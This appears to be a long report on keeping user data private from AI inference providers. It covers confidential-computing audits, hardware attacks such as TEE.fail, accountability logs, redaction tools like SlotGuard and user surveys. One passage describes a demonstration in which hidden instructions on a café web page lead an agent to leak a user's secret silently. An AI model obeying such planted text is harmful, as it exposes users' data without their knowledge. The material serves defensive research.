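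Other flaws would have let a server pass attestation while running unsafe software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes settings that the CVM loaded after the hardware had measured it. An insider could have used one of them to load a program that logged every message. Unlike the extra logging code in the Apple example, this would not have changed the measurement. Meta now restricts what these settings can contain.

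WhatsApp had also accepted old attestations, so someone who broke into a CVM once could have impersonated it indefinitely. The random number from the phone now prevents this. The servers that ran the models hadn't been checking the GPU's attestation, and Meta fixed that too.

Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly. The other eight had the two lowest ratings, but one of them matters for retention. In some error cases, the WhatsApp app could log part of the server's response, and Meta's plans allowed it to keep logs from phones for 30 or 90 days. Attestation can't detect this because the app logs the response on the phone. Meta said it relied on code reviews and on collecting as little data as possible.

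Two of the partly fixed problems were rated "high". Like Apple, Meta still doesn't have fully reproducible builds. WhatsApp had also accepted attestations from any genuine AMD processor, including one an attacker had bought. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each approved processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. This helps auditors trace the use of a processor known to be compromised, but the log doesn't show whether someone tampered with a processor before Meta approved it.

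NCC Group reviewed Private Processing separately and reported 21 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The auditors found most of these weaknesses in Meta's own implementation, not in AMD's or NVIDIA's hardware. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes, so a service that offers attestation may still be unsafe.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Trail of Bits did not test physical attacks. In the autumn of 2025, separate groups of researchers published three: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which newer servers use, and so affected the latest protections from Intel and AMD, as SecurityWeek reported.

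The attacks exploit a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, which reveals patterns to anyone watching the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defenses, identifies this weakness as a major cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

An attacker needs to open the server and install the device. For TEE.fail, the attacker also has to control the host operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A remote hacker would find this difficult, but a cloud company's technicians could have both kinds of access, and so would anyone attacking a server they had bought. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the hardware cost of WireTap and TEE.fail at under $1,000 each, and the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes.

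TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from CVMs on Intel and AMD processors. On fully updated Intel machines, it also obtained attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign its attestations. It used these keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software on a GPU outside any protected environment.

A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a copied attestation, which gained the dishonest server nothing in the Apple example. The key's holder can sign a new attestation that contains their own public key and the measurement of approved software. An agent's client software would find that the signature is valid and the measurement is in the log, then send the tax letter to an unprotected machine. WireTap showed that this works in practice by using a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network and obtain one of its central secrets.

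If the client accepts any genuine processor, an attacker can use a key stolen from a processor they own, without access to the provider's data center. They would still have to intercept the user's connection. Meta's restrictions on which processors its service can use are therefore important. The provider could also be the attacker. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warns that if someone forced Meta to extract a key from one of its servers, another computer could use the key to impersonate Private Processing.

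Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither plans to release a fix, according to SC Media. AMD had already said that SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent attacks of this kind. *TEE Anchor* explains that a full fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. An older Intel technology resisted such attacks by varying the encryption each time it wrote data, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

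For now, companies have to protect servers with locked buildings, staff rules and records of which machines they own, none of which users can check remotely. Google Cloud confirms that Apple's servers at Google use Intel's TDX, but Apple also requires evidence from a second vendor.

### A log of everything that leaves

Even if the hardware works perfectly, an agent has to send some information out of the CVM, for example to search the web, check a calendar or email an accountant. The provider may also want warnings about misuse. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for example, customers have to trust that the monitoring program sends OpenAI only a category and a severity.

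*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". User data stays inside the CVM unless the service first records exactly what it will release, who will receive it and why, in a record the user can read later. The researchers, who work at the company Acompany, built CORDE, a system that enforces the rule.

Before the agent sends anything out, CORDE submits the exact content to a log that runs in a separate TEE. The agent can send the content only after the log confirms that it has saved the entry, and only to the recipient named in that entry. The researchers also wrote a program that checks the agent's code for ways to bypass these steps.

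CORDE also has to stop the provider from hiding entries later. The log numbers each user's entries in order. When a user asks for them, the log signs the latest number together with a random value from the user. If the latest number is 40 and entry 23 is missing, the user's software reports an error. Before sending any data, the software also checks that the agent writes to the same log the user will read, so the provider can't show the user a different one.

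In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but its log contained the full outgoing message. A second agent inside the CVM then investigated the leak and reported its cause to the provider without including the secret.

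The researchers measured the overhead with AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on an NVIDIA H100.

| Measure | Without the log | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Average tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Successful tasks | 13.28 per cent | 13.28 per cent |

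The log added 0.44 per cent to the average time, though a faster agent would probably spend a larger share of its time waiting for confirmations. The agent failed most tasks with or without CORDE, so the failures are weak evidence about the log. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, the agent sent nothing.

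In the tax example, the log would show the agent's search of the mailbox and its reply to the accountant. It would show the text of the tax letter only if the agent sent that text to someone. If OpenAI's monitoring program used the same method, the customer could see whether an alert contained more than a category and a severity.

A user who gave the agent ten tasks a day would collect about 185 entries at the AppWorld rate. Few people would read them all, so most would need software to pick out the unusual ones. The provider could hide information in an entry, for example by encrypting it, but Shiina and colleagues assume a provider wouldn't risk leaving such evidence. They also assume the hardware is secure, so an attack like TEE.fail could defeat CORDE as well. If the log's servers all crashed at once, the entries could be lost, although the user would see an error instead of an incomplete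 list.

### Proof of computation and proof of deletion

Researchers are also developing ways for a provider to prove which model answered a request. A provider could save money by quietly using a smaller model or a less precise version of the advertised one, and customers would struggle to detect it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a method that needs no special hardware.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model and its settings without revealing them. After each answer, it produces a mathematical proof based on a random sample of the calculations. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

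If a fraction σ of the calculations is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss the wrong ones is (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song's default takes 105 samples from each of three groups of calculations and aims to catch a provider that falsifies at least half of a group. The chance of missing this is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have at most about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success (2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵). But a provider that falsified slightly less than half would be within the permitted limit. Customers could demand a stricter limit, but it would take more samples and cost more.

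The method is still too slow for everyday use with large models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes proofs of this type as requiring too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Song needed about 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at a lower security setting than the default. Checking a proof of that size took about 10 milliseconds.

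A faster version still wouldn't prove deletion. Song's proof shows that the provider holds a record of a calculation that produced the answer. A provider could summarize the tax letter with the promised model, supply a valid proof and keep the letter forever. The method requires the provider to save intermediate results until it has finished the proof. It hides the provider's model and settings from the customer, but the provider can still read the customer's prompt.

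As with Apple's servers, attestation can provide only indirect evidence of deletion, by identifying software that experts can inspect.

| Evidence | What it can show | How the provider could still keep the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable inference | The promised model produced the answer, within a set tolerance | By saving a copy |
| Attestation | Which software the server loaded | Through code that inspectors missed, or by defeating the hardware |
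| CORDE's log | What the service released, to whom and why | By a route that the software doesn't record, or by defeating the hardware |

### Can individuals get a leading closed model with attestation?

In late 2026, no service gave individuals general access to Claude, GPT or Gemini with attestation that their own software could check. Google's Private AI Compute comes closest. It runs Gemini models and uses attestation to connect the phone, but people can reach those models only through Google's built-in features. Apple's most demanding features have the same restriction. Shiina and colleagues describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on confidential AI as still under way.

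A company can offer attestation while keeping its model secret. Meta logs hashes of its private models without releasing the files. For OpenAI and Anthropic, cost and the wish to monitor misuse are probably bigger obstacles than secrecy, given how much both companies have argued for keeping or searching past requests.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, Talaria, in which the customer controls the CVM and the provider keeps its model on ordinary GPUs. The CVM converts the text into a matrix of numbers, *E*, and disguises it by adding a random matrix, *M*. The provider multiplies this sum by the model's secret weights, *W*, and returns (*E* + *M*)*W*, which equals *EW* + *MW*. The CVM then subtracts *MW* to get *EW*, the result it needs.

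The CVM has to calculate *MW* without knowing *W*. It therefore makes *M* by multiplying a secret matrix, *S*, by a public one, *P*. The provider has already supplied *PW*, so the CVM can calculate *MW* as *S*(*PW*).

In tests, attacks that normally recovered more than 97.5 per cent of the text's tokens recovered an average of 1.34 per cent. But the published equations appear to leave some information exposed. *P* has fewer rows than columns, so *Pv* = 0 for some nonzero vectors *v*. For these, (*E* + *SP*)*v* = *Ev*, so the provider can calculate some undisguised combinations of the original numbers. An attack designed around this might recover much more of the text. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and providers that break the protocol.

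For now, someone who wants attestation for a personal agent needs an open-weight model from a service such as Tinfoil, and client software that sends nothing if the attestation check fails.

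## SlotGuard: removing private values before they reach the provider

People whose agents use Claude or GPT can't yet get the confidential inference available for some open-weight models, but they can change what the agent sends. A program on the user's machine can replace private values in each request with substitutes, then restore the real values when the model's instructions come back. SlotGuard, which Xia and Park presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, does this for file paths, names and credentials.

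Xia and Park assume that the provider answers each request correctly but may keep whatever it receives. They trust everything on the user's machine, including the harness, the tools and the files. SlotGuard therefore doesn't protect against malware on a laptop, or against hidden instructions in a web page that trick the agent into sending data elsewhere. It also needs a harness that the user controls. With OpenAI's dots or Meta's Muse, the tools run on a company's computer, so the user can't install the filter.

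### How SlotGuard replaces a path and a key

SlotGuard processes prompts, command output and file contents before the harness adds them to the context. It treats values that identify a person, organization or machine, such as paths and email addresses, differently from values that give access, such as passwords and API keys.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to upload a letter about a colleague's dismissal to a document service. The agent lists her files and reads a settings file that contains the service's API key. The path below is Xia and Park's example, and the keys are invented.

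| Value | On Alice's machine | In the request to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| File path | `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` | `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` |
| API key | `sk-4Tq9vLx2Rm7c` | `sk-8Hn3wPz6Kd1f` |

1. SlotGuard finds the path and the key, and saves each one in a local table with its substitute. It uses the same substitute for the rest of the session, so the model can tell when two commands refer to the same file.
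2. The model writes an upload command that contains the substitute path and the fake key.
3. SlotGuard checks that both substitutes are in its table and that the path is in a folder the agent may use. It then inserts the real values, and the harness runs the command on Alice's machine.
4. SlotGuard filters the command's output before the next request, in case an error message repeats the real key.

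SlotGuard leaves the legal folder and PDF extension in the file path because the model needs that information. If it replaced every path with `PATH`, the model couldn't distinguish one file from another. Replacing a key with `API_KEY` may cause the model to respond as if Alice forgot to enter one, or to write a command that doesn't work. A fake key in the right format avoids both problems.

For paths and other identifying values, SlotGuard calculates an identifier with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

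identifier = HMAC*ₖ*(type ∥ value)

Here ∥ means joining the two pieces of text, and *k* is a secret that changes with each session. The same file therefore gets a different identifier in each session, and the provider can't match the identifiers directly. The table uses numbered names in place of these identifiers for readability. The provider may still connect the sessions through the parts of the path that SlotGuard leaves unchanged.

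SlotGuard finds most private values with fixed rules for email addresses, common key formats and similar patterns. An optional small model on the user's machine looks for sensitive names that the rules miss, such as a customer's name in a filename. SlotGuard also keeps a record of related values, which helps when a key is split into two pieces and neither looks like a key.

### What the tests found

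Xia and Park created 30 artificial sessions with 9,229 file paths and another 200 sessions with 852 planted credentials. Without protection, the paths exposed 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive. SlotGuard removed all of these and all 852 credentials. Labeled placeholders, a simpler method, let through the 200 keys that appeared in pieces, or 23.5 per cent of the credentials. SlotGuard's record of related values therefore accounts for the entire difference between the two methods.

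The perfect score covers only values that the researchers had marked or planted. In a separate test on 30 filenames, the rules alone found 40 per cent of the sensitive ones, and adding the small local model raised this to 100 per cent. SlotGuard also handled 23 of 24 deliberately difficult inputs. It failed on the other by accepting a path outside the permitted folders, `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, where an administrator's private login key is usually stored.

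The researchers then gave four models the same 200 tasks. They compared SlotGuard against no protection, generic labels, and placeholders based on the rules of VibeGuard, a free tool.

| Model | No protection | Generic labels | VibeGuard-style placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
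| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The result was similar on 160 questions based on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. Scores with SlotGuard matched the unprotected scores for three models and were 7.5 percentage points lower for DeepSeek. But this test measured only whether the model chose the right file, which is the information SlotGuard tries to preserve. The results could be worse for an agent that has to understand and answer mail.

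SlotGuard's filtering rules take about 14 millionths of a second per turn, while its optional local model takes about three-quarters of a second. The effect on total time depends on the provider's model. Tasks using DeepSeek averaged 4.7 seconds with SlotGuard and 1.3 seconds with placeholders, while tasks using Kimi averaged 5.8 and 26.2 seconds, respectively. The researchers suspect that some models had to retry more often when they received confusing substitutes.

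Xia and Park haven't tested SlotGuard on real sessions with naturally occurring private data or compared it with commercial secret scanners. They also haven't tested it against someone trying to work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

Users can check some of this themselves by reading SlotGuard's public code, or by planting canaries and recording the traffic, as cereblab did with Grok Build. However, a simple search of the recorded traffic could miss a canary sent in pieces. SlotGuard might have caught the secrets in the unredacted .env file that Grok Build sent to its model, but it wouldn't have stopped the program from separately uploading the whole repository.

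### What the provider still sees

In Alice's example, the provider still learns that she has a PDF in a legal folder and wants to upload it. The command probably names the document service, and the format of the fake key may confirm which one. If the agent opens the letter to check it, its text also goes to the provider. SlotGuard could replace Bob's name, but the letter would still describe a dismissal and might give his job title, start date and office.

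Details like these can be enough to identify someone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people in anonymous records by searching for matching public information. One test used film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. When the agents had the fewest clues, they identified 79.2 per cent of the people, compared with 56 per cent for an older matching method. Agents also identified specific people from redacted conversations with AI systems, which are similar to what an inference provider would have in its logs.

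*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) recommends judging anonymization by whether someone can still identify the person, as well as by how many private details it removes. Xia and Park don't test whether people can still be identified, and they say that SlotGuard is not full anonymization.

### Keeping credentials in a vault

It is safer for the agent never to read a key. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, add-ons that give agents new abilities. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities it found. Developers often print values while debugging, and the output ends up in the agent's context.

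A vault keeps the API key outside the context and the agent's code. The agent names only the service, and the vault then adds the key to the request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for the company that makes the vault.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments with 16 security checks in total. In one, the agent's code sent GitHub a request without a key, and the reply showed that it was logged in, so the vault had added the key. The researchers couldn't find the key in the code's environment variables or in its copy of the request. The other experiment used FRED, an economic data service, and included a search of common locations for credential files.

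In both experiments, the researchers also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to check whether the vault attached keys to requests for the wrong address. It didn't, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no key.

All 16 checks passed, but the FRED connection failed because the vault was set to send the key in a request header, while FRED takes it as part of the web address. The researchers count this as a malfunction, not a leak.

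The results are useful, though the test was small and run by the product's maker. They show that the agent's code couldn't easily get the key, but not how well Corvic protects its own copy. The researchers didn't verify how the company encrypts stored keys, which administrators can access them or whether it deletes them properly. A user who moves a key into a vault has to trust the vault's operator with it.

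A vault also doesn't limit what an agent does with its access. If a connection has permission to delete files, the agent can delete them without seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues estimated that, on a scale up to 25, the vault reduced the risk of pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the risk of connections with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. A vault doesn't hide what the agent retrieves either, such as the mail in an account it opens with a vaulted password.

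Some consumer agents keep credentials separate from the model, as dots do with passwords from 1Password. But the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software generally still handles secrets in improvised ways, without a common standard.

### Why mail and medical documents are harder

The model can work with any string in the right format in place of a password, provided that the real one reaches the service. This doesn't work for most of what is in a letter, because the model has to interpret the content.

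Replacing private amounts with false ones can break even simple arithmetic. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has $1,234 in the bank and must pay $1,000 in rent. If a filter changes these amounts to $1,500 and $980, the model may do the subtraction itself and answer $520. The filter can't convert that to the correct answer, $234, because $520 isn't in its table of substitutes.

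The PAAC system replaces private values with labels such as BALANCE and RENT. The provider's model outputs an instruction to subtract one from the other, and the user's device does the calculation with the real numbers. Compared with earlier ways of dividing work between a device and the cloud, PAAC improved average accuracy by 15 to 36 per cent in tests and leaked two to six times less. The provider still sees the labels, and anything the local model fails to recognize as private reaches the provider unchanged.

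This could help with the amounts in the tax letter, but the prompt would still have to show whether the tax office was demanding or confirming a payment, and what the accountant had asked. Medical questions are harder. To answer whether a new prescription is safe with someone's other medicines, the model needs the names of the drugs, the doses and probably the person's conditions. The answer will be useless if a filter strips out these details, but leaving them in gives the provider the most sensitive part of the document, even if the name is removed.

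### Using a local model

If the whole model runs on the user's own computer, no inference provider receives the context, though web searches and outside tools can still send data elsewhere. But local models are weaker and need a lot of memory. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, runs in 18 GB, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. It scores 25 on an intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median for open models of similar size is 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, but the best closed models score far higher than 25. *AgentStop* (2026) puts the memory of typical phones, tablets and computers at 2 to 16 GB, with up to 64 GB in expensive machines. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, although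 the real gap might be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. Very small models are poor agents. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) found that none with fewer than five billion parameters completed more than 5.9 per cent of the standard tasks in AppWorld, while one with 12 billion completed 73 per cent.

A small model can still be useful if it only has to read. Radovič and colleagues had a cloud model write a program based on the user's request, without seeing any files or mail. The program ran on the user's device and used a small local model to answer short questions about the content, such as which of several emails matched a description. With the best cloud model they tried, this setup completed 60.7 per cent of the standard tasks, compared with 45.8 per cent for programs that had no local model. When the cloud model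 could read everything, it completed 81 per cent. A local model with two billion parameters did about as well as one with nine billion.

With this design, the cloud provider would receive the user's request about the tax letter but not the letter itself. If the program failed, the device would also send the error message so that the cloud model could fix the program. Error messages sometimes quote the data that caused the error. The researchers limited the local model to short answers, so their results don't show whether it could write a good reply to the accountant.

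## Survey evidence: what users think happens to their data

Training settings, retention terms and tools like SlotGuard help only people who know about them and roughly understand what they do. Surveys suggest that many chatbot users don't. Researchers know much less about people who use agents, because most research on this subject still concerns chatbots, where users choose what to type.

### A survey of 211 British chatbot users

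*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All used a chatbot at least once a month, and all but one had used ChatGPT. The invitation didn't mention privacy, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. Participants reported which of eight privacy precautions they had taken, then looked at mock-ups of a chatbot's settings and predicted what each setting would do.

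The average participant had taken 1.4 of the eight precautions. About 31 per cent had deleted their chat history, and 27 per cent had removed sensitive details from a prompt. Only 15 people, or 7.1 per cent, had opted out of training. In a larger survey of 3,270 UK adults (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), many people also didn't know how their data was used or that they could opt out.

Lack of awareness explains most of the 7 per cent figure, but not all of it. In the Malki survey, 150 people didn't know that they could opt out. The other 61 knew, and since only 15 people had opted out, at least 46 knew about the setting and left it alone. (The paper gives this number as 41, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

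Some of those 46 may not have minded. Three-quarters of all participants were slightly concerned or not concerned about companies training on their chats. But 42 per cent were quite or very concerned about someone forcing a chatbot to reveal other users' data, compared with 9 per cent for training. Training is one way such a leak becomes possible, because models can memorize parts of their training data. Malki and colleagues suspect that people think of training as general product improvement and don't connect it with this risk.

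Respondents were less familiar with human review. Although 91 per cent thought it possible for a company's staff to read someone's chats, only 40 per cent had considered this before the survey.

The survey is limited by its mostly university-educated sample and its reliance on self-reported behavior, which may differ from what participants actually did. Respondents who used several chatbots had about 18 times the odds of opting out, but that estimate is very rough because there were only 15 opt-outs.

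### Expectations about opting out and deletion

When asked what opting out of training would do, 54 per cent of respondents correctly said it would stop future training but leave what the model had already learned. Another 36 per cent thought the model would also lose the patterns it had learned from their data. The remaining 10 per cent expected the company to continue training on their data anyway. They were generally wrong, although Anthropic can still train on flagged chats and feedback after an opt-out.

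Participants also predicted what would happen after they deleted their chats. The last column gives the position under OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary terms.

| Expected result | Immediately or within days | Within weeks or months | Within years | Never | What normally happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't open the chats | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | Immediately |
| The company permanently deletes them | 88.2% | 6.6% | 0% | 5.2% | Within 30 days, with exceptions |
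| The model loses what it learned from them | 43.2% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 47.4% | Not for models already trained |

The answers about deleting a whole account were similar. The mistake about timing would have no consequences for most people, but it would matter to someone who deleted a chat after a quarrel or a medical scare and assumed a court could no longer obtain it.

The mistake about the model is harder to correct with better wording, because people expect companies to remove one person's influence from a trained model, which companies don't offer. Doing this reliably would mean training the model again from scratch. Researchers are working on methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, but Malki and colleagues knew of no company using them widely for language models.

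Earlier studies found similar confusion, although the products have changed since. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) combined real ChatGPT conversations with 19 interviews. Many interviewees misunderstood how ChatGPT produced its answers, for example by assuming it worked like a search engine. This made it harder for them to foresee that a model might memorize what they typed. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), only 11 participants (27 per cent) who were asked about privacy risks mentioned that chatbots store and use data, and few of them could describe what harm might follow.

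### Reading, understanding and having a choice

About 24 per cent of people in the Malki survey said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use, which is probably too high. Malki and colleagues cite another UK study in which fewer than 1 per cent of people clicked through to privacy policies, and they suggest that some participants counted shorter notices and help pages. It is understandable that people don't read these documents, which are long and difficult. Tao and colleagues connect this failure to read them with "digital resignation", in which people worry about privacy but feel unable to do anything about it.

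Users can read a setting and still misunderstand it. The participants who expected the switch to remove their data from a trained model had the setting in front of them. A more prominent link to the policy would not have helped them much, but a sentence beside the switch saying that it doesn't affect models already trained might have.

Other people understand what happens to their data but have no control that would change it. Grok Build's training setting didn't stop the program from uploading repositories. When a client's agent reads an accountant's emails, the accountant has no setting to change. Fourteen participants in the Malki survey expressed distrust or cynicism about the companies. One wrote, "I assume I have no protections other than safety in numbers." Others asked for controls they lacked, such as scheduled deletion or a choice about training during each conversation.

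Treating all three groups as careless would be a mistake, because education doesn't help people fix the problem if they have no usable control.

### What harmless-looking text reveals

People seem to trust keeping sensitive details out of their prompts more than any other precaution. In the Malki survey, 93 per cent were not at all willing to give a chatbot their banking details, even if the task required them, but only 21 per cent felt the same about their medical history. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes earlier research in which chatbot users similarly shared details of their health and habits but withheld information that identified them directly.

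This works only if people can tell which details are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can, with 240 American adults in June and July 2025. Each participant read four short comments and judged whether a language model could infer any of eight facts about the writer, such as age, income or occupation. The researchers had chosen comments from which a model could infer one of these facts.

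Participants identified the correct fact 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. They did best with location, at 67 per cent, and worst with occupation, at 21 per cent. Only 8 per cent got all four right. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

The participants then tried to rewrite each comment to hide the fact, and succeeded 28 per cent of the time. In one comment, the writer said that people "respected me driving them around more" after a 30th birthday. A participant rewrote this to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", but the model could still infer that the writer drove a taxi.

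ChatGPT succeeded with 50 per cent of its rewrites. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in prompts, succeeded with 24 per cent when it replaced details with placeholders and 12 per cent when it made them more general. Both Rescriber figures cover only the comments in which it found something to change. Rescriber is designed to remove explicit personal information, not to prevent inferences, so this was a hard test for it. The drawback of using ChatGPT is that the user would first have to send it the original text.

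Paraphrasing was the most common way people rewrote the comments, and the least effective. Making a detail vaguer or leaving it out worked better. The percentages for each method are higher than the overall 28 per cent because the sample was deliberately chosen to include roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites.

The comments were synthetic, and the participants knew the study was about privacy. People might take more care with their own information, or they might be less alert in an ordinary conversation. With an agent, they would often have no chance to rewrite anything, because the agent collects the text itself.

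### Do people know what their agents send?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people which files and accounts their agent sent to the provider and then checked the answers against a log. The closest is *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Most interviewees used Claude Code.

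In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood what their agents did. In the interviews, where people had to describe their understanding in their own words, almost half said they understood only partly or not at all. They were most confident about things they could see, such as changes to files, and less sure how the agent used their data. The participants were experienced professionals, so other users probably know less.

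Respondents' answers about permissions suggest that many people think of risk mainly as damage. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 98 per cent were more willing to grant a request if the agent could only read. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting a file. But the provider normally receives whatever the agent reads, so reading is the permission that matters most for disclosure.

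At the same time, 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59 per cent said the same about email or other personal information. Someone could hold both views and still expose a tax letter by giving an agent read-only access to a folder, having forgotten the letter was there. The survey didn't ask what participants thought happened to a file after the agent read it.

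Permission requests are a weak safeguard because people stop reading them. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and about a fifth approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Only 26 per cent said they watched which files their agent read, although 46 per cent wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. One person imagined a map of every folder the agent had accessed and what it had read there. Claude Code and Codex already record much of this in their local logs, so a developer could build such a map without the provider's help.

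*PrivWeb* (2025) includes interviews about agents that operate websites and apps through the screen. Interviewees were generally unsure what these agents collected and hadn't looked at the privacy policies. Some believed that an agent could collect company files stored on their laptops, which the researchers count as a mistake. That belief would be wrong for an agent confined to a browser, but correct for one like OpenClaw with access to the whole disk. The word "agent" covers both kinds, so people need to know which one they have.

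Other research measures people's preferences rather than their knowledge. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and an offer worth $200 did not persuade people to give an agent unrestricted access to their data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used hypothetical situations to study which factors affect people's decisions to share data with an agent. These preferences are useful for choosing default settings, but people with strong preferences may still not know that their own agent violates them.

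### Zero data retention and "privacy mode"

No study appears to have examined whether developers understand zero data retention (ZDR) or the "privacy mode" settings in coding tools. Salerno and colleagues didn't ask about either. One interviewee thought about where code was sent and whether a company might train on it, and another felt more comfortable when the employer hosted the model. Neither answer shows whether the interviewee could have told a training setting from a retention setting.

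This is a serious gap, because developers often make the choice for everyone who uses their product. A simple survey could ask developers which parts of an agent's work remain stored under ZDR. Many might answer incorrectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic list many exceptions and classify similar features differently.

### Labels about protected hardware

The best evidence on hardware protection comes from *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), by McCall, Carreira and colleagues. They tested short explanations of trusted execution environments (TEEs) on 966 American adults. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would store their data in the cloud, protected by a TEE. In some versions, the data would help develop AI, but participants weren't judging AI assistants. The data dates from January to May 2024, before Apple released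 Private Cloud Compute.

Only about 7 per cent of participants had already heard of trusted execution environments (TEEs). In the first of two surveys, each participant read one of 12 explanations and answered ten true-or-false questions. They correctly answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about what a TEE does, but 71.5 per cent of those about what it doesn't do. For example, 87 per cent knew that the research or development team could access their data, but only 57 per cent realized that the same team could steal it.

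Plain explanations worked best, especially when they named a specific threat. Some participants read that a TEE protects data even when other software on the computer is malicious. In three of the four scenarios, their odds of correctly answering a question about malicious software were 2.7 to 3.7 times those of participants whose explanation left this out. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 70 per cent of people would otherwise answer correctly, odds 3.7 times as high would raise that to about 90 per cent.

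Better understanding didn't make respondents noticeably more willing to use the product. In every scenario, 20 to 22 per cent were definitely willing. Many respondents worried about things a TEE alone doesn't resolve, such as who worked on the team, whether those people might misuse the data, and what would happen to the data when respondents no longer wanted it stored.

*Trust TEE?* (Musale and Lee, 2023), an earlier survey of 1,049 American adults, had more encouraging results. It found that TEEs in the cloud made people significantly more comfortable with smart home devices collecting their data. McCall and colleagues think the difference may come from the questions, which were about particular kinds of data sharing in the 2023 survey and about safety and willingness in general in theirs.

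Neither study tested attestation labels in an AI service, and no published study appears to have tested whether people understand or act on a name like Meta's "Private Processing". Even after a valid attestation, someone still has to work out whether the software keeps user data. Participants in the 2026 study struggled with this kind of further step, which suggests that users of AI services would too.

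### Remedies that researchers have tested

McCall and colleagues also gave some participants a list of frequently asked questions. The list greatly improved their answers to the two questions it covered directly, but made them more likely to answer some questions about the limits of TEEs incorrectly. The table shows this result alongside those for the other remedies. An odds figure below 1 means that fewer people answered correctly.

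| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Naming a threat that a TEE prevents | Odds of a correct answer about that threat 2.7 to 3.7 times as high in three of four scenarios |
| List of questions and answers about TEEs | Odds 3 to 43 times as high on the two topics it covered, but 0.26 and 0.36 times as high on two questions about limits, each in one scenario |
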